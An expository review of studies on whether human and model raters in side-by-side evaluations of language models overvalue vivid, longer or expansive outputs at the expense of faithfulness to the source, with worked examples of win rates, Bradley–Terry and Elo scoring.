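# Human raters' preference for vivid, expansive language-model outputs over faithful ones

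## What side-by-side evaluation measures

In side-by-side evaluation, a rater sees two language-model outputs for the same input and picks the better one or declares a tie. Raters may be crowd workers, trained annotators, experts or ordinary users. Many requests, such as rewording an email or summarising an article, have no single right answer for a computer to check, so developers use raters' choices as a proxy for quality.

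Side-by-side evaluation is an imperfect measure of quality. A rater shown two rewrites of a sentence may pick the fuller, more dramatic one even when it changes the sentence's meaning. Researchers disagree about whether this is a bias or a fair response to better writing. Part of the problem is that a single vote can reflect several qualities, and many evaluations don't specify which one raters should judge.

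### From a vote to a score

The best-known side-by-side evaluation is a public website that began as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena. As Chiang, Zheng and colleagues described it in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a user types any request and two unnamed models answer it. The user reads the answers side by side, then votes for one, continues the conversation until a winner emerges, or presses "tie" or "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. Chiang and colleagues asked for comparisons instead of scores because they saw no easy way to hold so many different people to one grading scale. By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. Constantin reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) that the site has since grown into a business with annualized revenue of 100 million dollars from its paid evaluation service, and that every major laboratory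 uses its leaderboard.

Arena users decide for themselves what "better" means, so their votes don't measure the same thing as votes in tests that specify what to judge. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), an evaluation of models that converse in speech, raters are told which capability to judge, choose between two anonymous responses on that basis, and briefly explain their choice.

The simplest summary of many votes is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer a system's output. It means little until one knows what happened to the ties. Tadimeti, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica*, compared the rewrites of a small Microsoft model with those of a much larger one, GPT-5-Chat. After extra training the small model won 29.66% of comparisons, lost 64.29% and tied 5.95%. Its win rate is therefore 29.7% if a tie counts as nothing, 31.6% if one throws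 the ties out, and 32.6% if a tie counts as half a win. Tadimeti and colleagues also add wins and ties together, which gives 35.6%. (The votes came from a model judge, a language model used in place of a rater. That judge was GPT-5-Chat itself, so the figures serve better as arithmetic than as a verdict on the small model.)

Ties matter far more on the Arena. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three sets of Arena votes in which roughly 30 to 40% were ties. The standard rating update counts a tie as both a win and a loss, which pulls the two ratings together as if the rater had found the systems equally good. Tang and colleagues doubted that ties mean this, and found that leaving them out of the updates made the ratings slightly better at predicting later votes, by 1 to 3% in relative terms. How close two systems were in rating barely predicted whether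 they would tie, but the easiest requests were 1.37 times as likely as others to end in a tie. That last figure calls for some caution because GPT-4.1 rated the difficulty of the requests. The general point still applies to rewriting, where two outputs may tie because both are faithful or because the rater saw no difference worth a vote.

Win rates have another weakness, which *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) sets out: an average counts every win alike, whoever the opponent was. The Arena deliberately pairs systems of similar strength, so a strong system meets strong opponents and its raw win rate sinks. The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that turns pairwise choices into one strength score per system. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. If system A has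 strength a and system B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Suppose a is 1.2 and b is 0.4. The difference is 0.8, exp(−0.8) is about 0.45, and 1/1.45 is about 0.69, so A should win 69% of its comparisons with B. If a third system, C, has a strength of −0.1, B should beat it 62% of the time and A should beat it 79% of the time, even if no rater ever compared A with C. Adding 10 to all three strengths would not change these percentages, because the formula uses only the differences between strengths. In practice, a computer starts with the votes and looks for the strengths that best fit them. It can do so only if some chain of comparisons connects every system to every other. The basic formula doesn't account for ties, but statisticians have built extensions that do.

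A model that gives each system a single strength score needs only 49 free numbers to describe the 1,225 pairs formed by fifty systems. It cannot represent circular preferences, which raters might well produce if they preferred A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its brevity and C to A for its colour. More important here, the score does not record why raters preferred one output to another. A system could win 69% of its comparisons because raters admired its prose or because they failed to spot a change of meaning, and its score would be the same.

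Developers also use the formula in training. A reward model learns from pairs of outputs to predict which one raters will prefer, and developers then train the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. Raters' preferences can therefore shape future systems as well as the rankings of current ones.

### Length, vividness, creativity and faithfulness

Length is the easiest of the four to measure because it only requires counting. Verbosity bias is a preference for the longer output when its content does not justify that preference. *Does style matter?*, a post from LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, compares a hypothetical model that is accurate but terse with one that is less correct but writes long, "flowery" answers, and concludes that no single scale can determine which is better. LMSYS then added differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model,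 a correction called style control that Arena still uses.

Length and flowery wording occur together in that example, but either can occur without the other. Vividness is how strongly wording calls up an image or a feeling, and it doesn't require more words. "Plunged" is more vivid than "dropped" but no longer. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) examines a closely related quality, sensationalism, which is the use of urgent or exaggerated language to stir an emotional reaction. To measure it, annotators saw four statements at a time and chose the most and the least sensational.

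Creativity concerns how new the wording or ideas are, and a rewrite can be inventive in its phrasing without being dramatic. Tadimeti and colleagues had their model judge score novelty and closeness of meaning separately, each from 1 to 5. Training on cautious rewrites raised the small model's meaning score from 4.75 to 4.92 and lowered its novelty score from 3.59 to 2.92. They did not count the loss of novelty as a decline in quality, though a rater who likes fresh phrasing might have done so.

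Faithfulness is the degree to which an output keeps the source's stated and implied meaning, without additions, losses or changes. It is separate from factuality, which *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) defines as consistency with world knowledge. An output can therefore be true but unfaithful. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a news article about a London mayoral election that never mentions the year. A model's summary added "2016", which was correct but not in the article.

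One way to test faithfulness is to ask whether the output follows from the source. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to the sentence "it is cold and wet". The rewrite "it is cold and windy" fails because the source doesn't mention wind, and "it is not cold and wet" fails because it contradicts the source. "It is cold" passes because everything in it follows from the original, though Gogoulou and colleagues accept that it is an imperfect paraphrase. The test therefore catches additions and contradictions but misses omissions, so a full check of faithfulness also has to ask whether the source follows from the output.

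Expansive wording elaborates, intensifies or dramatises. It often makes text more vivid and sometimes makes it longer, but it can still be faithful. For example, "Rain hammered down from dusk to dawn" is more expansive than "it rained heavily all night" but means nearly the same thing.

### Kinds of meaning shift

A meaning shift is a small change in degree, certainty, cause, scope, emotion or content between source and output. The examples below are invented.

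| Kind of shift | Source | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | Rents rose a little. | Rents soared. |
| Certainty | The drug may shorten recovery. | The drug shortens recovery. |
| Cause | Children who read at bedtime slept longer. | Bedtime reading made children sleep longer. |
| Scope | The vaccine worked well in adults under 40. | The vaccine worked well in adults. |
| Emotional tone | The council rejected the plan. | The council callously rejected the plan. |
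| Added content | The bridge closed on Monday. | The bridge closed on Monday over safety fears. |
| Lost content | The bridge closed on Monday, except to buses. | The bridge closed on Monday. |

Real sentences tend to mix changes in scope, causation and certainty. Wührl and colleagues cite a scientific paper that found a correlation between fathers' conversations about weight and dieting among adolescents. The popular report said that parents' talk about weight could cause eating disorders in kids. This broadens the scope and turns a correlation into a causal claim. It also lowers the certainty, because the paper stated its correlation confidently and the report only says "could".

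Shifts of this sort are older than language models. Wührl and colleagues studied 800 pairs of findings, each matching a paper with a news story or tweet whose overall content agreed closely with it. Even so, 54% of the reports changed the causal relation, 60% changed the level of certainty and 49% were more general than the paper. Language models make similar changes. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) quotes an abstract reporting that a vascular procedure "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients with no conventional surgical options left. One model's summary called it a safe and effective treatment option, which may be true but goes further than the quoted finding.

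People find these changes hard to label. In the Wührl study, annotators with a degree in the relevant field or a closely related one agreed only weakly, with a kappa of about 0.2 for cause and for scope (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Annotators in the Gogoulou study reached 0.90 on a comparable measure for English paraphrases, but they had a simpler task. They judged only whether the output followed from the source, yes or no, and most of their unfaithful examples contained hard errors such as a swapped name, a wrong number or a missing "not". The study's list of error types doesn't include changes in degree, certainty or cause. High agreement on hard errors doesn't show that raters will agree about a softened "may" or a dropped "slightly".

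### An invented example

Suppose a user asks for a rewrite of one sentence from a business report and receives two.

- Source: "Sales fell slightly in the second quarter after the new pricing began."
- Faithful rewrite: "After the new pricing took effect, second-quarter sales dipped slightly."
- Expansive rewrite: "The new pricing sent second-quarter sales tumbling, a stark warning for the months ahead."

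The faithful version reorders the sentence and replaces two verbs. The expansive version changes a slight fall to a tumble. The source puts the new pricing before the fall, so a reader may suspect a link, but "sent" states that the pricing caused the fall. The expansive version also adds a warning about the months ahead that has no basis in the source, and the word "stark" adds alarm.

Length explains very little of this. The source has twelve words, the faithful rewrite ten and the expansive one fourteen. Without its last clause, the expansive rewrite is "The new pricing sent second-quarter sales tumbling", which is shorter than the faithful version at seven words but still changes the degree and cause. A rater with no stake in the company could easily prefer the expansive sentence because it has a stronger verb and gives the reader a reason to care. A manager who had to answer for the quarter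 would probably disagree.

### When the expansive version is the wrong choice

Rewriting, translation and summarising should be judged against the source, so a rater who picks the version with the tumbling sales has picked the worse output. Tadimeti and colleagues say that rewriting short texts calls for adherence to the input's meaning "rather than stylistic creativity", since a single substitution can change that meaning, as when their small model turned a company's "obligations" into "debts". Peters and Chin-Yee accept that a broad claim in a summary may be well supported and may help lay readers, but where a user has asked only for a summary, they count any departure from the scope of the original as a fault.

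Fiction and open brainstorming have no source that the output must match. A story prompt requires the model to invent things, and *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that additions in creative writing and dialogue may even be necessary to keep the reader interested, provided they introduce no false facts. If the user had asked for the opening line of a novel about a failing company, the tumbling sales would be the natural choice.

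Many cases between these are disputed. Maynez and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that a good sports report draws on knowledge of the game to add colour and context, and that researchers had reached no consensus on whether a summary may contain true information that isn't in the source. They favoured allowing it, although over 90% of the additions in their data, made by models of that time, were wrong. A request to make a sentence "punchier" also falls in between, because it allows a stronger verb but hardly allows the model to add a new cause.

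Whether a preference is a bias depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. LMArena describes the human preferences it collects as "subjective, diverse, and complex", and if the aim is to record what people like, a vote for the expansive rewrite is accurate. The same vote misleads a hospital that uses the ranking to choose a system for summarising patient notes. An evaluation for the hospital might need a faithfulness gate, a rule that an output cannot win on style if it changes the meaning.

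One view is that raters overvalue expansive wording even when the task calls for faithfulness, so scores based on their votes reward systems for drifting from the source. The other is that fuller, more vivid wording often makes a text better, and raters who choose it are responding to real quality.

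## The case that raters overvalue expansive wording

A rater can tell at a glance that one output is fuller or more dramatic than another. Checking whether it agrees with the source takes longer, because the rater has to compare the two claim by claim. Critics of side-by-side evaluation argue that a single overall judgment therefore gives too much weight to qualities that are quick to see and too little to faithfulness.

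### Cheap and costly cues

Suppose a newspaper editor compares two summaries of a forty-page report on air quality. One opens with "Toxic air is killing the city's children". The other says that the report found a link between pollution and childhood asthma. The editor feels the force of the first summary immediately, but has to read or at least search the report to learn that it never mentions deaths. Force, fullness and polish are quick to notice, while faithfulness takes time to check. The checking is also hard, as the weak agreement among the annotators in the Wührl study showed.

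Suppose every rater finds one of two versions more vivid but would reject it on noticing that it changes the meaning. If only 30% check closely enough to notice, the vivid version wins 70% of its comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model, that gives it a lead in strength of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, over a version that all of these raters would have chosen if they had checked. Collecting more votes would make the 70% estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias, because the mistakes all favor the vivid version.

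The assumptions favor the critics, because some raters may notice a small change of meaning and accept it for better prose. Their votes would not be mistakes by their own standards. To show that raters overvalue expansive wording, critics need evidence that visible qualities influence votes and that hard-to-find errors influence them too little.

### Deliberately flawed answers

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, looked for that evidence by planting errors in answers themselves. They started with a public set of 80 questions for testing chatbots and dropped those on mathematics, coding and estimation, which take extra effort to judge, and those on role-play and creative writing, where tastes differ. For each of the remaining 40, GPT-4 wrote six answers of about 100 words and six of about 50. At each length, one answer was correct, one had a single minor factual error, one had several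 minor errors and one had several major errors. The other two were factually correct, but one imitated an advanced learner of English who makes spelling mistakes and the other an intermediate learner who makes grammatical ones. GPT-4 sometimes left out the errors, so Wu and Aji reviewed every answer by hand and edited where necessary.

The minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. The major ones were hard to overlook. One answer on coping with stress recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day and practicing "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

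Pairing the twelve versions in both orders for every question produced 5,280 comparisons. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, 377 crowd workers in the United States judged them. Workers had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice, though most people need about 50 seconds to read two 100-word answers once. Twenty experts, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200 comparisons, spending about two minutes on each. GPT-4 and Claude-1, an early Anthropic model, also served as judges.

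Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, which chess players use. Elo has the same curve as the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale, but it updates the ratings after each comparison. If version A has rating R_A and meets version B with rating R_B, A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Its rating then changes by 32 × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Ratings start at 1000, and a lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%. The order of the comparisons affects the result, so Wu and Aji repeated the calculation 10,000 times in random orders. Each cell below gives the long version's rating, then the short version's.

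| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 / 970 | 1162 / 1029 | 1482 / 1096 | 1320 / 1052 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 / 1002 | 1137 / 964 | 1415 / 988 | 1265 / 997 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 / 952 | 1024 / 873 | 1206 / 851 | 1182 / 891 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 / 937 | 892 / 832 | 861 / 710 | 979 / 782 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 / 941 | 1138 / 986 | 1213 / 824 | 1126 / 841 |
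| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 / 921 | 1108 / 855 | 771 / 582 | 904 / 662 |

The long version has the higher rating in every cell. That proves little by itself, because 100 correct words usually help a reader more than 50, and the model judges' instructions listed level of detail among the criteria. A better test compares a long answer with errors to a short one without them. Crowd workers rated the long answer with several major errors at 1025 and the short correct answer at 970, which implies that the long one would score about 58% against the short one. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its crowd rating by 121 points, compared with 66 points for filling it with major errors.

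The experts showed the opposite preference. Halving an answer's length lowered its rating by 133 points, while major errors lowered it by 270, so the short correct answer finished well ahead of long ones with major errors, such as the one about Floga. Minor errors are harder to find, and the experts penalized them much less. They rated the long answer with several minor errors nearly the same as the short correct one (1024 and 1029). This roughly fits the argument that raters rely more on cues that are easy to check.

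GPT-4 went further and rated the long answer with several minor errors (1206) above the short correct one (1096), as did Claude-1. Wu and Aji read GPT-4's explanations and found that it sometimes detected major errors but still chose the longer answer. Both models are now several generations old, so their ratings show how model judges behaved in 2023 and aren't a guide to current ones.

The crowd ratings suggest a good deal of careless voting, which pulls every rating towards 1000. They run only from 921 to 1091 in the table (926 to 1086 in Wu and Aji's text), while the experts' run from 832 to 1162. Crowd workers also rated the short answer with one minor error above the short correct one, which is hard to explain as a preference. Some of their leniency towards errors may therefore be general inattention. Even so, length affected their ratings more than accuracy did. The expert ratings rest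 on only 200 comparisons, about 33 for each version, so a gap of a few points between them means nothing.

In the version published at COLING, a computational linguistics conference, Wu and Aji (2025) keep their original conclusion that judges rate answers with factual errors more favourably than short or ungrammatical ones. The experts' ratings only partly support this. Experts preferred the long answer with grammatical mistakes (1108) to the long one with several minor factual errors (1024), so they didn't simply value polish over truth.

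### Rating accuracy separately

Wu and Aji's remedy is the Multi-Elo Rating System, in which judges compare each pair of outputs on accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, and each criterion gets its own Elo rating. The idea comes from translation research, where evaluators often score how well a translation reads separately from how well it conveys the original.

GPT-4's judgments improved considerably when it rated accuracy and helpfulness separately. On accuracy, it gave the short correct answer 1158 and the long answer with several minor errors 993, the reverse of their order under the single score. It still favored length, but mainly in its helpfulness ratings, where the short answer scored 1009 and the long one 1248.

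Crowd workers hardly improved when asked about accuracy alone. They gave 963 to the short correct answer, 955 to the short answer with several major errors, and 1036 to the long answer with several minor errors. Experts were better at finding errors, but they still rated the long answer with minor errors and the short correct one almost equally for accuracy, at 1044 and 1040.

Length also affected accuracy ratings when there were no errors to find. Experts gave the long correct answer 1180 for accuracy and the short correct answer 1040, which gives the long answer an expected score of 69% against the short one. Wu and Aji defined accuracy as factual correctness and logical consistency and counted coverage under helpfulness, so the long answer shouldn't have rated higher for accuracy just because it got more things right. Its fullness seems to have made it look more accurate. If so, asking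 about accuracy separately can't fully prevent this bias, because some raters will judge by appearances instead of checking.

### Length and elegance in ordinary comparisons

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) tested which answers raters prefer when no errors had been planted in them. Mechanical Turk workers, drawn from a pool of 130 who had passed a paid qualification round, compared GPT-4's answers with human-written ones on language tasks that included dialogue, reading comprehension and summarisation. They often preferred GPT-4's answers, and often preferred those of the older GPT-3.5 too. Workers who chose a model's answer often ticked greater length, a more elegant style and more information as their reasons, while those who chose the human answer tended to cite brevity.

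Both sets of answers scored well for correctness, so the workers weren't generally choosing style over truth. The result shows only that workers favored longer, more elegant answers among those that were mostly acceptable. The checklist also offered "the style is better" as a reason, which may have led more workers to give that reason.

Another task in *The Generative AI Paradox* shows that people can find subtle errors when asked to. Workers picked the correct response from several candidates. For summaries and for dialogue based on a document, the hardest wrong candidates came from altered sources in which the researchers had swapped up to two names or similar details, so they read well but contained errors. Human accuracy stayed high, while GPT-4's accuracy on summaries fell from 100% with easy wrong candidates to 19% with hard ones. This supports the critics, because it suggests that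 raters have an ability they don't use when asked for an overall preference. The support is limited, because a swapped name is easier to spot than a missing qualifier such as "may".

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 models in ten Indian languages. Three native speakers and GPT-4 judged each of 21,690 pairs of answers to questions on health, finance and local culture, and the speakers gave a spoken reason for each choice. Both the humans and GPT-4 slightly preferred the longer answer, and the preference grew with the difference in length. When the gap was between 40 and 100 words, GPT-4 chose the longer answer about 60% of the time. The humans were slightly more biased towards length than GPT-4.

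The preference for longer answers weakened when the difference in length exceeded 100 words. Watts and colleagues suspect that the longest answers contained gibberish, since models at the time were often poor in these languages. If they are right, raters stopped rewarding length once the extra words were visibly bad, as one would expect of people who use length as a rough sign of quality. Some of the preference may also have been deserved, because the length analysis doesn't hold quality constant and a stronger model may have had more to say.

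*PARIKSHA* also reports a result that counts against the critics. When annotators had marked both answers in a pair as hallucinated, human raters picked a winner in only 53% of cases, while GPT-4 picked one in 87%. In nearly half of these pairs, people declined to reward the more convincing of two bad answers. They spent around five minutes on each item, far longer than the 20 seconds that Wu and Aji required, which may have helped.

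The same annotators, however, described the temptation the critics have in mind. Most found choosing between two answers easier than scoring one at a time, because they didn't have to evaluate every aspect in detail. Scoring an answer for hallucinations required them to search online, and they liked side-by-side evaluation partly because it let them skip that work.

### From factual errors to changes of meaning

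Most of the evidence so far concerns length or factual error, while the critics' claim concerns vivid wording and faithfulness. Wu and Aji's raters had no source text, so they judged factuality, not faithfulness. Evidence that raters dislike short answers also doesn't establish that they prefer vivid ones.

Raters should miss a small change in certainty or degree more often than a claim about ten cups of coffee a day, because it is less conspicuous. But someone judging a one-sentence rewrite has the source on the same screen and can check the rewrite against it in seconds, without a search engine. The argument that raters rely on cues that are easy to check over cues that are hard to check is therefore weakest for short rewrites. It is much stronger for summaries of long documents, and stronger still for translations from a language the rater can't read.

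Some of the closest evidence also comes from translation. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had language models revise their own literary translations. Annotators at professional translation companies then assessed more than a million translated words in seven language directions. They marked errors by type, which produced separate scores for accuracy, fluency, and style and terminology, and gave each translation an overall score from 0 to 100. The table shows how many points each score changed when the model was told only to improve the translation.

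| Model | Overall impression | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +3.7 | +3.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.3 | −2.3 | +2.2 | +4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +3.1 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | +2.0 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +6.5 |

For three of the four models, the overall impression improved while accuracy fell. A developer who collected only the overall score would have recorded an improvement and missed the loss of meaning. These losses were small, though. A more elaborate method, in which the model worked through research, drafting, revision and proofreading, cut GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy by 6.0 points, and the overall impression fell by 5.0 even though fluency rose by 2.4 and style by 1.4. The annotators, professionals who were marking errors as they went, let better prose make up for a slight loss of accuracy but not for a serious one.

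Tan and colleagues also had professional translators compare DeepSeek-V3's first drafts with its revisions side by side, using passages of 200 to 300 words in German and Spanish. The translators preferred the revision for fluency in 76.5% of comparisons and the draft in 2.0%, and the rest were ties. They preferred the revision for accuracy in 50.0% and the draft in 15.7%, even though DeepSeek-V3 had scored slightly lower on accuracy after revision in the error-marking.

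A critic would say that the smoother version looked more accurate than it was, much as the longer answer did to Wu and Aji's experts. But the revised Spanish passages may have been better translations. The error-marking covered seven language directions and the side-by-side test only two, and most of the revisions' advantage came from Spanish. Excluding ties, the revisions won 37 of 40 accuracy comparisons in Spanish and 14 of 27 in German.

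Some evaluations hide the source text, so raters cannot check whether a translation is faithful. In *(Perhaps) Beyond Human Translation*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024) built a system in which copies of GPT-4 Turbo play the staff of a translation company. The system translated Chinese web novels into English, and readers in the United States compared passages of about 150 words with rival translations without seeing the Chinese. They preferred the system's version in 52.1% of comparisons with a human translation and 55.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo working alone. The system also had the most varied vocabulary, scoring 119 on a standard measure of lexical diversity, compared with 89 for the human translation.

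The margins are slim, and the readers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict, with kappas of 0.17 and 0.11. The design is more revealing than the result, because the readers judged the translations without seeing the original. Wu and colleagues defend this on the ground that people who buy a translated novel don't read the original, which is fair if the aim is to measure enjoyment. But it means that the share of raters who can check the meaning, in the earlier arithmetic, is zero, so they can compare an embellished passage with a faithful one only as English prose.

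The same system can stray far from a short source when it polishes the wording. Given the clumsy English line "Adapt the old, accommodate the new to solve issue", it produced a Chinese slogan that translates back as "Inheritance and innovation are equally important to meet contemporary challenges". Wu and colleagues call such output more polished and idiomatic, and acknowledge that it departs from the literal meaning. No human readers voted on this line, but without the original in front of them, they would have had little reason to object to it.

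There is also some direct evidence that people enjoy livelier wording in serious texts. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters tended to prefer scientific texts that a language model had improved, especially for clarity and excitement, though they chose the human original in a substantial share of cases. Excitement ratings are a closer measure of vividness than word counts, but they don't show whether the livelier version still reports the same findings. The result therefore supports the critics' claim that raters like vivid wording but leaves open whether that wording is less faithful.

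*AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) compared professional translations of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels with those of an elaborate language-model system. Automatic metrics scored the machine translations higher, but readers leaned towards the human translations when they judged whole excerpts and significantly favoured them when they read closely. The clearer preference under close reading fits the idea that first impressions and careful judgments can differ. However, readers often chose whichever version they believed was human, and preferring a professional to a machine isn't the same as preferring plain wording to vivid wording.

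The most direct counter-evidence comes from a study of rewriting that Tadimeti and colleagues ran before building their model judge. People rated short rewrites for information preservation, naturalness and conciseness. They generally accepted new word order and vocabulary, but "strongly penalized" subtle changes of fact or intent and unsupported inferences. Tadimeti and colleagues give no figures for this study, so the size of the penalty is unknown. The raters also had short texts and an explicit instruction to judge whether the information was preserved. By the critics' own argument, people should catch changes of meaning in those conditions.

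## The case that fuller and more vivid wording is a real quality

Defenders argue that many raters read both outputs, understood them and liked the fuller one better. They consider this an ordinary preference rather than a bias, and they reject the critics' assumption that these raters made a mistake.

### Why raters might be right

Accurate prose can still fail if it is too dull to finish. Someone who gives up halfway through a leaflet on heart disease learns nothing from the second half. Longer answers also often contain more information, so a rater who prefers them will often be right, and an evaluator who penalises length may unfairly lower an answer's score.

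Readers also have preferences that neither length nor undetected errors can explain. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) presents 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, chosen after the researchers screened out objective defects and large differences in length. According to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), 11 professional evaluators trained for eight hours and then scored each text from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional resonance. They still found some texts better than others. However, the researchers kept pairs that showed a clear preference, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often readers prefer one text to another.

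The most serious part of the defence concerns who gets to decide what "better" means. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, treat a reader's judgment as a weighted sum of a text's features:

U_j(x) = w_j1 · x_1 + w_j2 · x_2 + ... + w_jd · x_d

Here x_1 is how much of the first feature the text has, w_j1 is how much reader j cares about that feature, and d is the number of features. Suppose output A scores 0.9 for richness of language and 0.4 for development of its theme, while output B scores 0.5 and 0.8. A reader with weights of 0.7 for richness and 0.3 for theme gives A 0.75 and B 0.59. A reader with the opposite weights gives A 0.55 and B 0.71. Neither has misread the outputs; they vote differently because their weights differ. An evaluator who calls the first reader biased is therefore just applying the second reader's weights.

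This reasoning depends on readers perceiving the features correctly. If a rater prefers a summary without noticing that it includes an invented death, the preference doesn't show that the rater gives accuracy little weight. The defence therefore applies only to informed preferences.

### Two kinds of reader

Marco and colleagues wanted to explain why some studies find that readers prefer stories by language models while others find the reverse. They combined five existing datasets, with 1,471 short narratives and 101 readers who didn't know which texts came from a model. The largest dataset has 1,056 stories rated by ten Mechanical Turk workers. The other four datasets produced very different results.

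| Texts | Readers | How often they preferred the model's text |
|---|---|---|
| 122 film synopses of about 80 words, half by a small language model | 68 business students | 57.6% |
| 65 comic stories from a single prompt, 60 of them by models | 10 creative writing students | 23.0% |
| 180 film synopses of about 600 words, 60 by the author Patricio Pron and 120 by GPT-4 | 6 literary experts | 13.1% |
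| 48 short stories, 12 from *The New Yorker* and 36 by models | 7 critics and writers | 2.2% |

Marco and colleagues used a computer to measure 17 features of each text, including sentence length, variety of vocabulary, the number of different rhetorical devices and how much the emotional tone varied. For each reader, they listed the pairs of texts that the reader had scored differently, calculated how the two texts differed on each feature, and trained a classifier to predict which one the reader had scored higher. They used the features the classifier relied on most to estimate how much weight that reader gave to each feature.

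Sorting the 101 sets of weights into two groups, without using any information about expertise, put most of the business students and Mechanical Turk workers in one group and most of the critics and professional writers in the other. The creative writing students were split. Sentence structure, vocabulary and readability were the strongest predictors of readers' choices in the mainly non-expert group, while range of themes, variety of rhetoric, sentence rhythm and emotional movement mattered more in the mainly expert group.

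The fact that a classifier relies on a feature doesn't show whether readers wanted more of it or less, so Marco and colleagues looked at the texts each group tended to favor. The small model's synopses had longer sentences than the human ones (28.2 words against 25.0) and more deeply nested clauses, yet scored as easier to read. The business students seem to have liked elaborate prose as long as it was accessible. The experts favored Pron, whose sentences varied more in length than GPT-4's. Pron's emotional tone also varied more, around a roughly neutral average, while GPT-4's synopses stayed mostly cheerful.

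Neither group simply preferred more dramatic writing. The synopses that the business students favored used fewer kinds of rhetorical device than the human ones, an average of 0.7 against 1.7. The experts preferred Pron even though GPT-4 used slightly more kinds.

Marco and colleagues conclude that a universal standard of good writing may be an oversimplification, but their evidence has some gaps. The students compared a small model with synopses that weren't by professional authors, while the critics compared larger models with Pron and *The New Yorker*, so the fall from 57.6% to 2.2% combines a change of readers with a change in the human texts. The two profiles have the same weakness, because a feature can predict a reader's choices only if it varies among the texts that reader saw. The vocabulary measure also looks faulty, because it divides one count by another, which can't give a negative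 number, yet the averages for the short synopses are −239 for the model and −646 for the humans.

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with postgraduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared excerpts by trained writers with excerpts by models. When the models worked from a prompt alone, the trained readers preferred the human writing for quality by about eight to one, while general readers chose the model's excerpt in 50 to 62% of trials, depending on the model. Both groups judged under the same conditions, so the gap between experts and other readers doesn't come only from the choice of texts.

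The general readers' agreement on quality was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.08, while the trained readers reached 0.41. If the general readers had a strong common liking for one kind of prose, they should have agreed more often about which excerpt had it. They hardly shared a taste, which weakens the defense that the two groups simply had different legitimate tastes.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) casts doubt on the idea that ornament is what ordinary readers enjoy. With prompted models, expert judges preferred the human text for quality in 82.7% of comparisons, 38.7 percentage points more often than lay judges did. After researchers fine-tuned the models on the work of particular authors, both groups preferred the models' writing, and the gap shrank to 6.7 points. The paper suggests that fine-tuning removed clichés, awkward phrasing and "overly ornamental language". Lay judges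 also moved towards the models, by 12.9 points, so if the models did become less ornate, it didn't put those judges off. Fine-tuning probably changed much else about the writing, so it is hard to attribute the shift to the loss of ornament alone.

### Originality that fits and originality that doesn't

Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, asked 26 professional writers to read passages of fiction closely and judge individual phrases. A phrase counted as creative only if it made sense by itself, fitted the passage and struck the writer as original. The researchers also calculated how rare each phrase's word sequences were in the trillions of words used to train the models.

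Unusual phrases were more likely to be creative, but even for the most unusual quarter, the writers didn't find the phrase creative in about 91% of their ratings. Skilled readers can also find a plain sentence more effective than an elaborate one. GPT-5 described a character praying "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which is unusual but didn't fit its passage. A human author's "Even when you're here, you're not here" counted as creative although its word sequences are common.

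The same study tested whether these qualities predict which text people prefer. GPT-5 marked the original phrases and the ill-fitting phrases in two sets of 450 comparisons. In one set, three expert writers had compared imitations of famous authors written by trained writers and by models. The other set came from ordinary Arena users. Saakyan and colleagues divided the number of marked phrases by the number of words, so a text couldn't score higher just by being longer.

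Experts tended to choose the text with more original phrases (odds ratio 1.88, where 1 means no link). The link was weaker for Arena users (1.24) and narrowly missed statistical significance. Arena users were also less likely to choose a text with more ill-fitting phrases (0.77), but ill-fitting phrases had no detectable link with experts' preferences.

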